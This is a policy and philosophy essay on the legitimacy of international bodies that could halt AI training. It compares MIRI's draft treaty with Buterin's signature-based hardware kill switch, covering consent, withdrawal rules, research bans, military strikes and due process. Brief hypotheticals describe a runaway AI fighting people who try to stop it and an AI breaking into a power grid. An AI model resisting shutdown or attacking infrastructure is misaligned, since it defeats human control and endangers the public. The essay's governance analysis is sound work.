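The mechanism relies on digital signatures. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Manufacturers would add a tamper-resistant chip to industrial AI hardware but not to consumer devices. Each week, the chip would require a new message with valid signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. If any signature were missing, the hardware would stop.

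The signed message might read "AI hardware may run until 14 March". It doesn't specify a device, so a message that unlocks one machine unlocks all of them. If the three bodies sent the message privately to favour an ally, anyone else who obtained a copy could use it too. The chip could also require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that anyone can read. This would rule out private delivery.

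Buterin wants this all-or-nothing property because governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, and he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. A law can exempt them in one sentence, but exempting them from the signature scheme would require different hardware, which random inspections might find. The same property distinguishes the scheme from US export controls on chips, which Buterin criticises for trusting one side and not the other.

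However, the scheme covers only hardware made after it begins. If all the older chips stay in use, the world's total compute would have to grow tenfold before withholding a signature could cut it by 90%, and a hundredfold before it could cut it by 99%. Even then, the cut would only return the world to the compute it had when the scheme began. Scher and colleagues raise this problem for any plan that monitors only new chips. They argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so their draft requires governments to track down existing chips.

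Buterin could answer that the share matters too. If a runaway AI were fighting people trying to stop it, having a tenth or a hundredth of the compute might decide the outcome. That is plausible for an AI that needs a lot of hardware to run, but less so for one that has already become efficient. Buterin concedes that the scheme is a stopgap, since a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today.

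### A week without the third signature

In a hypothetical case, the scheme has run smoothly for several years. One Wednesday, an AI system breaks into the controls of a power grid, and its developer cannot explain why. The current permission lasts until Monday. Two of the three bodies sign the next one, but the third withholds its signature because it decides that the incident is the kind of warning the scheme exists to act on.

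Nothing changes until Monday, so a laboratory that expected the refusal would have a few more days of training. Then the signature scheme stops every piece of equipped hardware, whoever owns it and wherever it is. Large training runs halt, including military ones. So do the data centres that run finished models for the public, because the chip's shutoff applies to both uses. A company using AI to answer customers' questions would lose its service along with the laboratory that caused the alarm.

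Laboratories that had saved their partly trained models could resume training once all three bodies signed again. A two-year pause would mean 104 consecutive weeks without all three signatures. Buterin gives one to two years as a goal but describes no rule that would force a body to sign after that, so one body could extend the pause indefinitely against the wishes of the other two. The owners of idle hardware worth billions of dollars would have a growing incentive to bypass the chip.

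The hardware could also stop by mistake. Buterin expects the scheme to cause developers little harm until someone uses it, but this holds only if three organisations meet a deadline every week. If each independently met it 99% of the time, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown within a year would be about 79%. At 99.9%, it would still be about 14%. Signing several weeks ahead would reduce this risk but delay a deliberate halt by as many weeks.

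### What happens when nobody agrees

The two designs have opposite defaults. The MIRI draft bans large training runs from the day it takes effect until the rules change. The signature scheme allows hardware to be used to train anything, including superintelligence, as long as all three bodies keep renewing their permission.

If relations between the United States and China broke down and their officials stopped cooperating, but neither country left the treaty, the ban above 10²⁴ FLOP would stay in force. No run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could start, because each needs both inspectors. People could still use existing models. A similar breakdown among the three signing bodies would shut down all the equipped hardware in the world within a week. Both designs default to stopping in a deadlock, but the signature scheme's shutdown would be far more disruptive, so the bodies would be under much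 more pressure to settle.

Critics would also have to challenge a halt differently under each design. Under the draft, the ban can continue for decades without any new decision, and a critic would have to persuade every Council member to change it. Under the signature scheme, a halt lasts only while at least one identifiable body keeps refusing to sign, so critics would know each week whose decision to question.

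The two designs also depend on obedience at different points. A laboratory subject to the draft has to decide whether to obey, whereas the signature scheme would stop its chips directly. The people who need a reason to comply with that scheme are the manufacturers who install the chip, the governments that let inspectors in and the engineers who might know how to disable it. Most of them would have to be persuaded years before any halt, when there was no emergency to cite.

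### How close the world is to either

In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty to cap training compute worldwide. By December 2026, governments had signed several statements about frontier AI and founded a new international organisation, but had not given any international body the power to stop a training run.

The statement that comes nearest to proposing a new authority is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland on 21 September. Its first signatories were leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission. The number of countries had reached 21 by the next day (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The signatories want companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They also ask UN members to explore creating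 an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This institution could convene states over a dangerous training run, but the proposal gives it no power to halt one. The United States and China had not joined the initiative (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026).

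China has put its effort into a different body. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, as Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. The founding members include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, whose president also signed the September call. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists the organisation's aims as promoting international cooperation and global governance, and ensuring that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. These aims do not include a power to halt training. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the organisation at its launch. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying "every nation needs a seat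 at the table", a principle that the MIRI draft's two-member Council does not follow.

Nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers of frontier models to building mechanisms that can shut down the operations they control, "including during training and internal use". Developers control these mechanisms, and the declaration does not let any international body order their use. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but Google, Meta and xAI did not. Oversight remains with national authorities, so a government that wanted to halt a training run would have to rely on its own laws.

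Britain, one of the nine governments, also plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek what it calls a Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026 that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but did not list a power to halt training.

In September, OpenAI asked the United States to lead an international effort on technical standards for frontier AI, including systems that improve themselves, according to The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026). Such standards might define when a training run is too dangerous, but a separate body would need the authority to stop it. Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company proposed that frontier laboratories agree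 on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and that each laboratory prove its safeguards work before crossing the next limit. A laboratory that could not do so would have to hold back. This would be a conditional halt based on an agreement among competitors rather than the orders of a public authority.

MIRI also expects any adoption of its draft to be gradual. In the path it describes, the United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each country started tracking its own AI hardware. The two governments would then set up secure channels between their officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only after that. The September call and the Paris Declaration contain some of the same groundwork, including shared reporting of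 serious incidents, but neither has the signature of the two governments whose inspectors would have to approve every large run.

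## Consent of democratic states

A global body that imposes rules on a democratic country without its agreement seems to violate its people's right to govern themselves. Buchanan and Keohane accept this but add that the right is not absolute, because a majority that persecutes a minority can't use its own vote to rule out outside interference. They call the ongoing consent of rights-respecting democracies the democratic channel of accountability. An institution without this consent is presumptively illegitimate, though consent is never enough to make an institution legitimate. Not every democracy has to take part. Switzerland stayed out of the United Nations until 2002, and its absence hardly counted against the UN's legitimacy.

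How much the consent of democratic states legitimizes a halt authority depends on which states consent, whether they do so voluntarily, whether they can withdraw their consent, and whether their legislatures can review what the authority does. A treaty could do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Who consents

Every party to the MIRI draft consents once, by joining. After that, only members of the Executive Council can vote. China's seat does not in itself breach the Complex Standard, which allows undemocratic members but does not treat their consent as a source of legitimacy. The problem is that the United States would be the only democracy with a vote on the treaty's obligations, even if France, Japan, India and Brazil all took them on.

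Taiwan is a democracy and makes most of the world's AI chips, but Scher and colleagues do not expect it to sign the agreement. They suggest that it instead declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it already does under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China, which claims Taiwan as its own territory, would have a veto over the body that regulated Taiwan's main industry.

The Council may expand, although MIRI describes its membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China. Changing the governance structure requires an amendment, so either country could presumably block a new member.

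Public support for slowing AI does not fill this gap. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reports that more than 133,000 people have signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for international action on superintelligence. The signatures show that many people are worried, but not that anyone has agreed to a two-member Council. Neither a petition nor an opinion poll gives officials authority that voters could later take away.

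### Whether joining is voluntary

Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak democracy joins the WTO voluntarily, because it would lose so much by staying out. It could lose more by staying out of the MIRI draft agreement. Only parties may own or operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if unsupervised, and any sale of AI chips to outsiders would be refused by default. Other advanced chips, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, could go to outsiders only with the technical body's authorisation. Scher and colleagues would first offer reluctant governments benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, but they accept that economic sanctions might follow.

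A state can avoid the WTO's rules by not joining, but one that refused to join the halt would still face sanctions, and possibly force, if other countries had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Signing would therefore be weak evidence that a state accepted the central prohibition.

One defence is that some rules are not optional. In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, Lefkowitz (2016) argues that states may choose whether to accept common rules only where they can treat one another justly without them. States therefore may not reject rules against aggressive war or rules that allocate responsibility for pollution across borders. If a training run in one country could kill people everywhere, a ban on such runs looks similar, and pressing a reluctant state to observe it might not wrong that state.

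This is a good argument for pressing states to accept a limit and inspections, but states can have a duty to accept some common limit without having a duty to let Washington and Beijing set it. Lefkowitz also suggests that everyone on Earth has a roughly equal stake in climate policy, and he links equal stakes to an equal say. The risk of extinction is at least as widely shared, which strengthens the case for a common rule but weakens the case for letting two governments write it.

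### Leaving the treaty and changing it

The MIRI draft has no end date. A party can withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition that also appears in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft requires 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the convention.

During those months, the departing state must help the other members confirm that it will be unable to train dangerous systems after it leaves. It must place under Council-approved control, or permanently disable, every cluster larger than 16 H100s and assets such as advanced chip-making equipment. South Korea, a democracy with a large chip industry, would have to give up much of that industry to leave. A country that had never joined would at least start with the hardware it already owned.

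Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they readily find in earlier treaties. They have a serious reason for including them, since North Korea left the NPT and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. A halt that any party could leave with its chips intact would give the others little security. But a country's consent confers less legitimacy when withdrawing it would have ruinous consequences for that country.

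The amendment article gives other parties even less control. They may send recommendations, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. The Council circulates a proposed amendment to all parties with an explanation, and the amendment takes effect once every Council member agrees. Scher and colleagues comment that revisions would need substantial support from the parties, but the article does not require it. Two governments could therefore add to the obligations of every other party. A parliament that approved the original treaty would be accepting that others could change it later.

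The same rules can keep a halt in force after its supporters change their minds. Suppose that, twenty years after the treaty takes effect, most scientists believe they know how to build superintelligence safely. Every democracy, including the United States, wants to lift the ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP. China wants to keep it, perhaps because it expects its rivals to gain more from new models.

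China could veto a higher limit proposed by the technical body, and it could also block an amendment. All parties could argue for a change at the three-yearly review conference, but the article that creates the conference gives it no power to make one. The Director-General's emergency changes would not help, because they are temporary and meant for security risks. The only remaining option is withdrawal, but the democracies would then lose their large clusters and still be exposed to force if they started training. The United States, unlike Belgium, might be strong enough to withdraw and keep its chips.

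One undemocratic government could thus keep a worldwide halt in place against the wishes of every democracy. Under the Complex Standard, the halt authority would then be presumptively illegitimate, even if the democracies had joined willingly. The United States could also keep the halt in place against the wishes of every other country.

Scher and colleagues see the difficulty of loosening the rules as a strength, because it protects the halt from short-term pressure. Democracies bind themselves in this way too, most obviously through constitutions that a simple majority can't change, but a large enough majority can normally amend them. Under the draft, democracies couldn't loosen the rules without China's agreement, however large their majority.

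### What legislatures can review

Buchanan and Keohane think that the democratic channel works only if national legislatures can review a global institution's policies. Legislatures would probably have a large role at the start. Scher and colleagues note that the US Congress passed a law to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention and amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. But the draft's articles on the Council, amendment and withdrawal give legislatures no role in later decisions.

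Most legislatures would also lack two of their usual sources of influence, information and money. The technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, but the same article does not require it to do this for other parties. Only Council members pay for the regular budget, so the Canadian parliament, for example, could not threaten to withhold a contribution.

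Rost describes a European Union procedure that offers a modest model for legislative review. National parliaments have eight weeks to object that a proposed EU law deals with something member states should handle themselves. If the objections reach a third of the votes allotted to parliaments, the European Commission must reconsider. Parliaments first reached that threshold in 2012, when twelve objected to a proposed regulation on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but it attributed this to a lack of support among governments and did not accept the parliaments' objections. The procedure is only advisory, so the Commission could have gone ahead.

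A large training run takes at most about eight weeks, so a halt authority could not wait for parliaments before ordering one to stop. Parliaments could review the order while it was in force. A standing ban might last for decades, which leaves ample time for review.

### Consent to a hardware switch

Whether the signature scheme has the consent of democracies depends on which three international bodies hold the keys and who controls them. If most democracies belonged to all three and each body decided by majority, their delegates would take part in the decision every week. But if a single autocracy could stop one of the bodies from signing, it could shut down the hardware worldwide, even if every democracy and the other two bodies objected. An independent scientific academy might judge the danger better than diplomats would, but its signature would not count as any state's consent unless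 governments had some control over who signed.

Voluntariness is also a problem, because the governments of the countries that make the hardware could require manufacturers to install the chip, and anyone who bought the hardware would get the switch with it. Chile's data centres could be stopped even if its parliament had never voted on the scheme. Chile could avoid this only by relying on older machines, consumer devices or hardware from a manufacturer outside the scheme.

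Withdrawal would be slow even for a country that made its own chips. It could repeal the law requiring the switch, but that would free only new hardware. Existing machines would still need the three signatures unless their owners defeated the tamper-resistant chip.

The scheme's all-or-nothing switch protects weaker countries from favouritism, but treating countries equally is not the same as having their consent. A tax can apply equally to everyone and still be imposed on people who had no vote.

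### Does being necessary create a right to rule?

The best defence of the two-member Council is that no halt would work without the United States and China, which is hard to dispute, and that other countries can join later. MIRI also argues that an agreement could succeed without worldwide adoption, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter countries outside it.

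But a halt would also depend on Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based. If being necessary to a halt were enough to earn a vote, the Taiwanese and the Dutch should have votes too.

Being needed also gives a country bargaining power, which is different from authority. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking someone who knows better is therefore entitled to give orders. Someone whose help is essential is not entitled to give orders for that reason either. If only two ships can reach a sinking liner, the rescue depends on their captains, but that does not entitle the captains to decide where the survivors will live.

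Lefkowitz offers the defence more support. He argues that an institution that is neither democratic nor the product of a free and fair agreement can still have some legitimacy on instrumental grounds, if people treat one another more justly by obeying it than by following their own judgement. He draws on Joseph Raz, who adds that getting the right answer on the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself.

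Stopping a training run that might cause a catastrophe plausibly meets that condition. Deciding how many decades humanity should go without superintelligence less clearly meets it, because that decision also depends on what risks people will accept and what future they want. Necessity could therefore justify letting the Council stop a dangerous run without justifying its exclusive control over when the ban ends.

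Buchanan and Keohane might excuse an institution that failed one or two of their substantive criteria if there were no feasible alternative, having no institution would be bad enough, and the institution had the resources and political will to correct the failure. They do not apply this exception to consent, but extending it seems reasonable because consent, like the substantive criteria, is a presumptive requirement.

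In a real emergency, a two-member Council might meet the first two conditions. The possibility of adding members would not meet the third, because either founder could block any new member. A commitment to add members by a fixed date would be much better evidence of political will. Without one, necessity could excuse the lack of consent for a few years at most.

### Setting everyone else's limits

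A government outside the Council might fear that the two powers would use the halt to decide how far other countries could develop. The draft gives them considerable means to do so. The Council could cap the world's annual production of AI chips. Transfers of chip-making equipment, even between parties, would require the Council's consensus, so the Netherlands would need permission from both Washington and Beijing to sell an ASML machine to South Korea.

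The amendment article makes this worse because it does not require amendments to treat all parties alike. The United States and China could exempt a joint project from the training limit and keep the limit for everyone else. They would then control the most powerful technology in the world under a treaty that other countries had joined to prevent anyone from building it.

The draft is preferable to an unrestrained race, but that does not justify letting the two powers exempt themselves, and a rule against exemptions would not weaken the halt. A defender could reply that the draft, as written, binds the two powers as tightly as everyone else, whereas the NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons. American and Chinese companies also already lead AI development without the consent of other countries, and Scher and colleagues warn that without a halt, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling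 superintelligence.

### What would satisfy the criterion

A second version of the treaty shows that much of this is open to change. The website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has the same training limits but spreads power more widely:

| | MIRI draft | Website draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China at first | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
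| Council decisions | Consensus | Mostly by majority |
| Other parties | May join debates if the Council chooses them | One vote each in a conference that meets at least once a year |
| Runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve | The agency reviews them, and 30 days' silence counts as approval |
| Regular budget | Council members pay | All parties pay |

The website draft would give many democracies a continuing say, and no single state could keep the limit in place against a majority of the Council. But majority voting could make the halt too easy to weaken. Ten of the fifteen members make a quorum, so as few as six votes could raise the limit. Requiring ten votes to raise it would prevent this without giving any one country a veto.

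Each party's legislature could also vote every few years on whether to reaffirm the treaty, which would apply Buchanan and Keohane's suggestion of periodic reaffirmation. The treaty would not have to classify its members as democracies or autocracies, which China would be unlikely to accept. Anyone could count how many democracies had renewed their consent. If most refused, the treaty could require a vote on whether to continue the halt.

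To make joining more voluntary, the treaty could let countries outside it buy chips for running existing models if they accepted the same inspections. A country that withdrew could keep its chips on the same terms. New obligations would bind only the parties that ratified them, and any exemption from the limits would be open to everyone. If enough national parliaments objected to an order, the Council would have to reconsider it and publish its reasons, but the order would stay in force during the review.

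The signature scheme would need to name its three bodies and give democracies a real share of control over each. Countries that bought the hardware could adopt the scheme through their own laws before the switch took effect there. If a body refused to sign for more than, say, eight weeks, its member states could vote on whether to continue.

The United States and China would probably resist losing their vetoes more than any other change, since each would fear that the other could gather enough votes to loosen the limits. The treaty could let the vetoes expire after ten years. This would protect both powers while trust was lowest and eventually let the other members end the halt.

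## Minimal moral acceptability and the rights a halt could violate

A halt authority could have the continuing consent of every democracy and still imprison people unjustly or get them killed. Under the Complex Standard, consent does not excuse this, because a legitimate institution must also not persist in serious injustices such as violations of human rights. Applying this requirement to a halt means deciding which rights count.

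### How an interest becomes a right

Buchanan and Keohane build on Joseph Raz's idea that a right is a set of duties and entitlements that protects an interest. To show that something is a right, one must identify the interest, show that it matters enough to impose duties on others, explain why they owe those duties to the person who holds the right, and show that fulfilling them would significantly protect the interest. For a human right, the interest must be basic.

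An engineer's interest in not being killed easily passes the test. A company's interest in training a larger chatbot probably fails at the second step, because it is hard to see as a basic human interest. A scientist's interest in free inquiry falls between the two. Many people think it is important enough to create duties, but they disagree about how far those duties extend when the knowledge is dangerous.

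Such disagreements are one reason the list stops at physical security, liberty and subsistence. Another is that the criterion has to suit every global institution, including those with no special role in protecting rights. Due process counts as part of physical security, rather than as a separate item, wherever police and courts could harm people. A halt authority would create a similar threat, since its officials could accuse someone of secretly building superintelligence. By the same reasoning, people would need protection against false charges.

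The word "persist" also limits the criterion, so one wrongful raid, admitted and corrected, would not make the authority illegitimate. The MIRI draft leaves punishment and military action to member states, but the authority still shares responsibility for whatever its treaty requires or authorises, and for abuses that it knows about and could stop.

### Banned research and its penalties

The MIRI draft restricts four kinds of research: better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the compute limits, advances in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. The technical body divides this work into controlled research, which governments must monitor, and banned research, which they must prevent. Governments also may not assist or share banned research, including by teaching or publishing it, so a professor at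 a public university could not explain a banned training method to students.

The research ban restricts free inquiry and free expression, which are contested rights and not on the short list. The history that Scher and colleagues cite does not settle how far these rights extend. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out. When *The Progressive* planned to print the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, the government tried to stop it but then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law violated free speech. After a 1975 conference at Asilomar, biologists voluntarily accepted limits on recombinant DNA research, including a ban on certain dangerous experiments. The research ban alone would not make the authority fail Buchanan and Keohane's criterion, though someone with a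 longer list of rights might reject the ban.

The penalties come closer to violating a right on the short list. Each government must punish violations in proportion to their severity and harshly enough to deter them, but the draft sets no maximum sentence and does not mention a fair trial. Prison after a fair trial for a clear offence does not ordinarily violate the right to liberty. This offence might not be clear, because the Director-General's urgent changes can also move the boundaries of restricted research. A student could begin a project lawfully and be breaking the rules a day later. The draft does not require governments to spare people who had no notice of the change.

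In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might extend the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately seek superintelligence at the expense of everyone else. Intent would be central to such a trial, but a court that adopted the draft treaty's presumption that unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence would not need proof of it. The court could convict someone of one of the gravest crimes in international law for training an oversized translation model. Repeated convictions like this would violate rights on even the shortest list. The treaty could prevent them by allowing the presumption only in decisions to inspect or stop a training run, not in criminal trials.

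Most researchers would lose their careers but not their liberty, and this economic loss would threaten their subsistence only if they had no other way to make a living. The right against forced occupations does not cover it, because closing one profession to people does not force them into another. The hardship would still be real, and Scher and colleagues mention a useful precedent for reducing it. The International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, helped keep former Soviet nuclear researchers employed on peaceful work. A similar programme for AI researchers would also give them less reason to work for a secret project.

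### Interviews and monitoring of researchers

To check that nobody was doing banned research, American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were working in neighbouring fields. The technical body could track where these people worked, and the two governments could place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. Millions more have basic technical knowledge of AI. The loss of privacy would depend heavily on how many of all these people the authority counted as working in a neighbouring field.

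An interview with a foreign official can threaten more than privacy, which is also a contested right. Suppose a Chinese dissident studies neural networks in Paris while her parents live in Shanghai. A Chinese official who questioned her about her work could also hint that her parents might be harmed. The draft says that a researcher's home state may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but if "home state" means the country of her nationality, China would be overseeing it. The draft does not say whether she could refuse, bring a lawyer or ask for a different interviewer.

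Whistleblowers would get far better protection. Governments would have to prevent retaliation against them and their families, including imprisonment and violence, and offer them asylum. These protections would cover people who report breaches of the agreement or other activities that risk human extinction. A researcher who complained about a threatening interviewer would qualify only if the threat counted as a breach. Extending the same protections to everyone the authority interviews would hardly weaken the halt.

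### Sabotage and military strikes

The draft's Protective Actions bear most directly on physical security. If there is credible evidence that a government or anyone else is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to try, any party may sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. Seizing chips harms only an economic interest, unless guards or staff get hurt. A cyberattack might also cause only economic harm, but it could endanger patients if a hospital relied on the same systems. An air strike could kill people inside the building and nearby.

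Killing does not always violate the right to physical security. Most people accept that it can be justified in defence against a lethal attack, and Scher and colleagues appeal to states' right of self-defence. They require a Protective Action to be necessary and proportionate, and outside emergencies governments must first try other measures, such as sanctions. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not use the action to take territory or change a regime.

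But parties need only minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This puts the mission first, and the requirement of proportionality may do little to restrain it. Suppose officials believe a training run has a one in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. That is 800,000 expected deaths, so a strike that killed 10,000 civilians could look proportionate. Yet by the officials' own estimate, 9,999 in 10,000 such runs would have killed nobody. When the feared harm is human extinction, almost any strike passes this test, even on thin evidence.

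The draft's presumption about unauthorised training makes mistakes more likely. The Executive Council reviews each Protective Action afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Other parties also agree not to retaliate against an action that meets the draft's conditions.

Scher and colleagues argue that being explicit about force strengthens deterrence and lets the treaty limit its use. States do use force against weapons programmes without any such treaty, as Israel and the United States did against Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and that is a reason to write limits down. But these limits are too weak, because the clause as written would let governments repeatedly kill bystanders without breaking the agreement. An authority that tolerated this would fail the criterion, whether or not the use of force demands a stricter standard.

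Better rules could remove much of the problem. The treaty could forbid attacking people for their expertise and require attackers to cut a site's power or network connection where that would be enough. It could also require them to give staff time to leave, though not in every case, because a warning might let the project smuggle out its partly trained model. The treaty could also keep large clusters away from homes. Scher and colleagues chose not to require this, because many data centres are already near cities and they think these could probably be shut down without much collateral damage.

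### A switch that stops everyone

The signature scheme needs much less surveillance. The three bodies would not have to know who the researchers were, what they were studying or where they worked. Inspectors would check at random for hardware without the switch, but they would not interview anyone about ideas, and no lectures would be banned. This suits Buterin, who distrusts central control. It also reduces the risk of false accusations, since the bodies can refuse to sign without naming anyone.

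The danger to physical security comes from the switch itself. Suppose hospitals have come to rely on data centres to read scans and warn nurses when a patient is deteriorating. The three bodies fail to agree on a signature, and by Monday these services have stopped along with the training runs. Some patients may die who would have lived. Suddenly taking away a tool that hospitals had organised their work around is worse than failing to offer them a new one.

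An exemption for hospitals would undermine the scheme's all-or-nothing design. Hospitals could instead keep essential models on hardware without the switch. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (2025) reports that Buterin suggested limiting very large data centres to slow AI without holding back smaller projects. But the switch cannot distinguish harmless uses of a large data centre from dangerous ones.

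If the bodies warned hospitals years ahead and tested the backups, an unexpected death during a shutdown would be a tragedy but probably not a rights violation. The charge of persisting in serious injustice would be much stronger if the bodies learned that patients were dying for lack of backups and kept withholding the signature without trying to prevent more deaths.

### The blacklist and Yassin Kadi

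Buchanan and Keohane mention the UN Security Council's blacklists as an example of global rules that can harm individuals. On 12 October 2001, the United States designated Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, a terrorist. Five days later, at the United States' request and without giving Kadi a hearing, the Security Council's Sanctions Committee put him on its list of people associated with Osama bin Laden and al-Qaeda. The European Union then froze his funds. The Court of Justice of the European Union said in *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013) that such measures seriously disrupt a person's work and family life and expose that person to public suspicion.

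Kadi lost his first case in 2005. A lower EU court held that it could not review a measure that merely carried out a Security Council decision, except against the most fundamental rules of international law. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2008. It held that EU measures must respect fundamental rights even when they implement a UN decision, and that the EU had violated Kadi's rights by giving him neither the evidence against him nor a chance to answer it. The Sanctions Committee then released a summary of its reasons. The European Commission let Kadi comment on the summary but kept him on the EU list, although it had seen no other evidence.

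In 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to help the Sanctions Committee consider requests for removal from the sanctions list. Brick Court Chambers (2013), a set of London barristers, describes this as a response to the court's criticism. The Ombudsperson gathered information, spoke with the listed person and wrote a report. The Charity & Security Network says that the Ombudsperson recommended removing Kadi and that the Security Council announced his removal in October 2012, eleven years after listing him.

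The EU case continued, and in July 2013 the Court of Justice ruled for Kadi again. It examined five allegations. One was too vague to answer because it lacked the names of the companies and extremists involved and the dates of the events. The other four were specific enough, but nobody had produced evidence to support three of them against Kadi's detailed denials. The remaining one concerned a man Kadi had hired in 1992. The court thought this might have justified listing Kadi at first, but not keeping him on the list in 2008.

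Even with the Ombudsperson, the final decision under the 2009 resolution still belonged to the committee that had made the accusation. The court found in 2013 that, despite later improvements, the UN procedure did not guarantee effective judicial protection. For the court, such protection means that a judge can declare a listing unlawful and erase it from the record, which removal by a committee does not do. Such a ruling may help to restore the person's reputation.

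The blacklist is hard to judge under Buchanan and Keohane's criterion. Property is not on their short list of rights, and the Security Council did improve its procedure rather than simply persist with the original one. But a body that freezes a person's funds for years and cannot tell whether it has the right person comes close to failing the criterion, especially if the freeze threatens subsistence.

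### What the authority would owe a wrongly stopped laboratory

Halting a laboratory's training run imposes an economic loss on an organization, not a human being. If the authority halted the run only because it exceeded the limit, there might be little to dispute beyond the calculation. An accusation of secretly seeking superintelligence is much more serious, because it could lead to prison for the staff or an air strike on the building. The authority would then owe due process as part of its duty to respect physical security and liberty.

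The Court of Justice accepted that a first freeze of funds could come before a hearing, because a warning might defeat the purpose of the freeze. A halt authority could reasonably order a first halt before a hearing too, since a laboratory with a week's notice might finish its training run or hide the model. The authority would then have to give specific reasons and hear the laboratory as soon as possible. Before extending the order, it should hear the laboratory again and check whether the original reasons still held.

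The authority would also have to prove its facts. The court placed this burden on the EU because it is unfair to make people prove that an allegation is false. A halt authority could be required to show, for example, that the laboratory had used undeclared chips or a banned technique, but it would not have to show that the finished model would have caused a catastrophe. The treaty's limits already set how much risk to accept, and the hearing would determine whether the laboratory had crossed them.

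Some evidence would come from spies. The court held that judges should see secret evidence and decide whether the secrecy is justified. If it is, the accused may get a summary, and the judges should consider whether to give the evidence less weight because the accused could not respond to it fully. An independent tribunal could follow the same procedure for a halt authority. It would need the power to lift an order and clear the laboratory's name. It would also need a deadline of perhaps thirty days, because few companies could survive an eleven-year dispute.

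The MIRI draft offers much less. Only governments can raise a dispute, and a government accused of a breach has five days to explain itself, after which the matter may go to the Executive Council. The treaty would provide no remedy for a laboratory whose own government would not take up its case, or for a researcher with a complaint against that government.

The authority has a practical reason to offer fair review of its orders, because national courts would then have less reason to step in. Kadi won because European judges refused to enforce an international decision that they could not check. If courts refused to enforce an order to stop training, the laboratory might resume its run while the dispute continued.

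### Does a halt kill by delaying medicines?

Critics could argue that a halt violates the right to life of people who die while waiting for cures that more capable AI would have found. To limit this harm, the MIRI draft allows exceptions for medical training runs and encourages specialised research on diagnosis and drug discovery. But it would forbid a general-purpose model above the limit, even though such a model might find treatments that specialised systems would miss.

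One version of the complaint is duty dumping, because it assumes that an institution able to provide cures must have a duty to do so. This often leads to a second mistake, which is to infer that if cures are a matter of human rights, failing to provide them must be a serious injustice that destroys the institution's legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane reply that someone first has to show that the institution has the duty, and even being the only institution able to help is not enough to establish it. Assigning the duty so quickly also distracts from the difficult question of how to share the burden fairly. A halt authority therefore does not violate anyone's rights merely by failing to run a programme to cure cancer.

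This reply doesn't fully answer the critics, because a halt authority would stop other people from looking for cures. A town council can decline to open a pharmacy without wronging the sick, but it needs a good reason to forbid a pharmacist to open one. Having no duty to supply medicine itself is not a good enough reason. Similarly, the authority would have to justify its interference, and the more lives the forbidden work was likely to save, the stronger the justification would need to be.

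A halt may have such a justification. Drug regulators keep promising treatments off the market until companies have tested them, and some patients die in the meantime. Most people do not think this violates the right to life, because untested drugs can kill too. The case for a halt is stronger in one way, because a dying patient can accept the risk of an experimental drug but cannot accept the risk of superintelligence on behalf of everyone else. It is weaker in another, because regulators can usually learn whether a drug is safe by testing it on a few hundred people, while a ban on training prevents anyone from testing the forbidden model.

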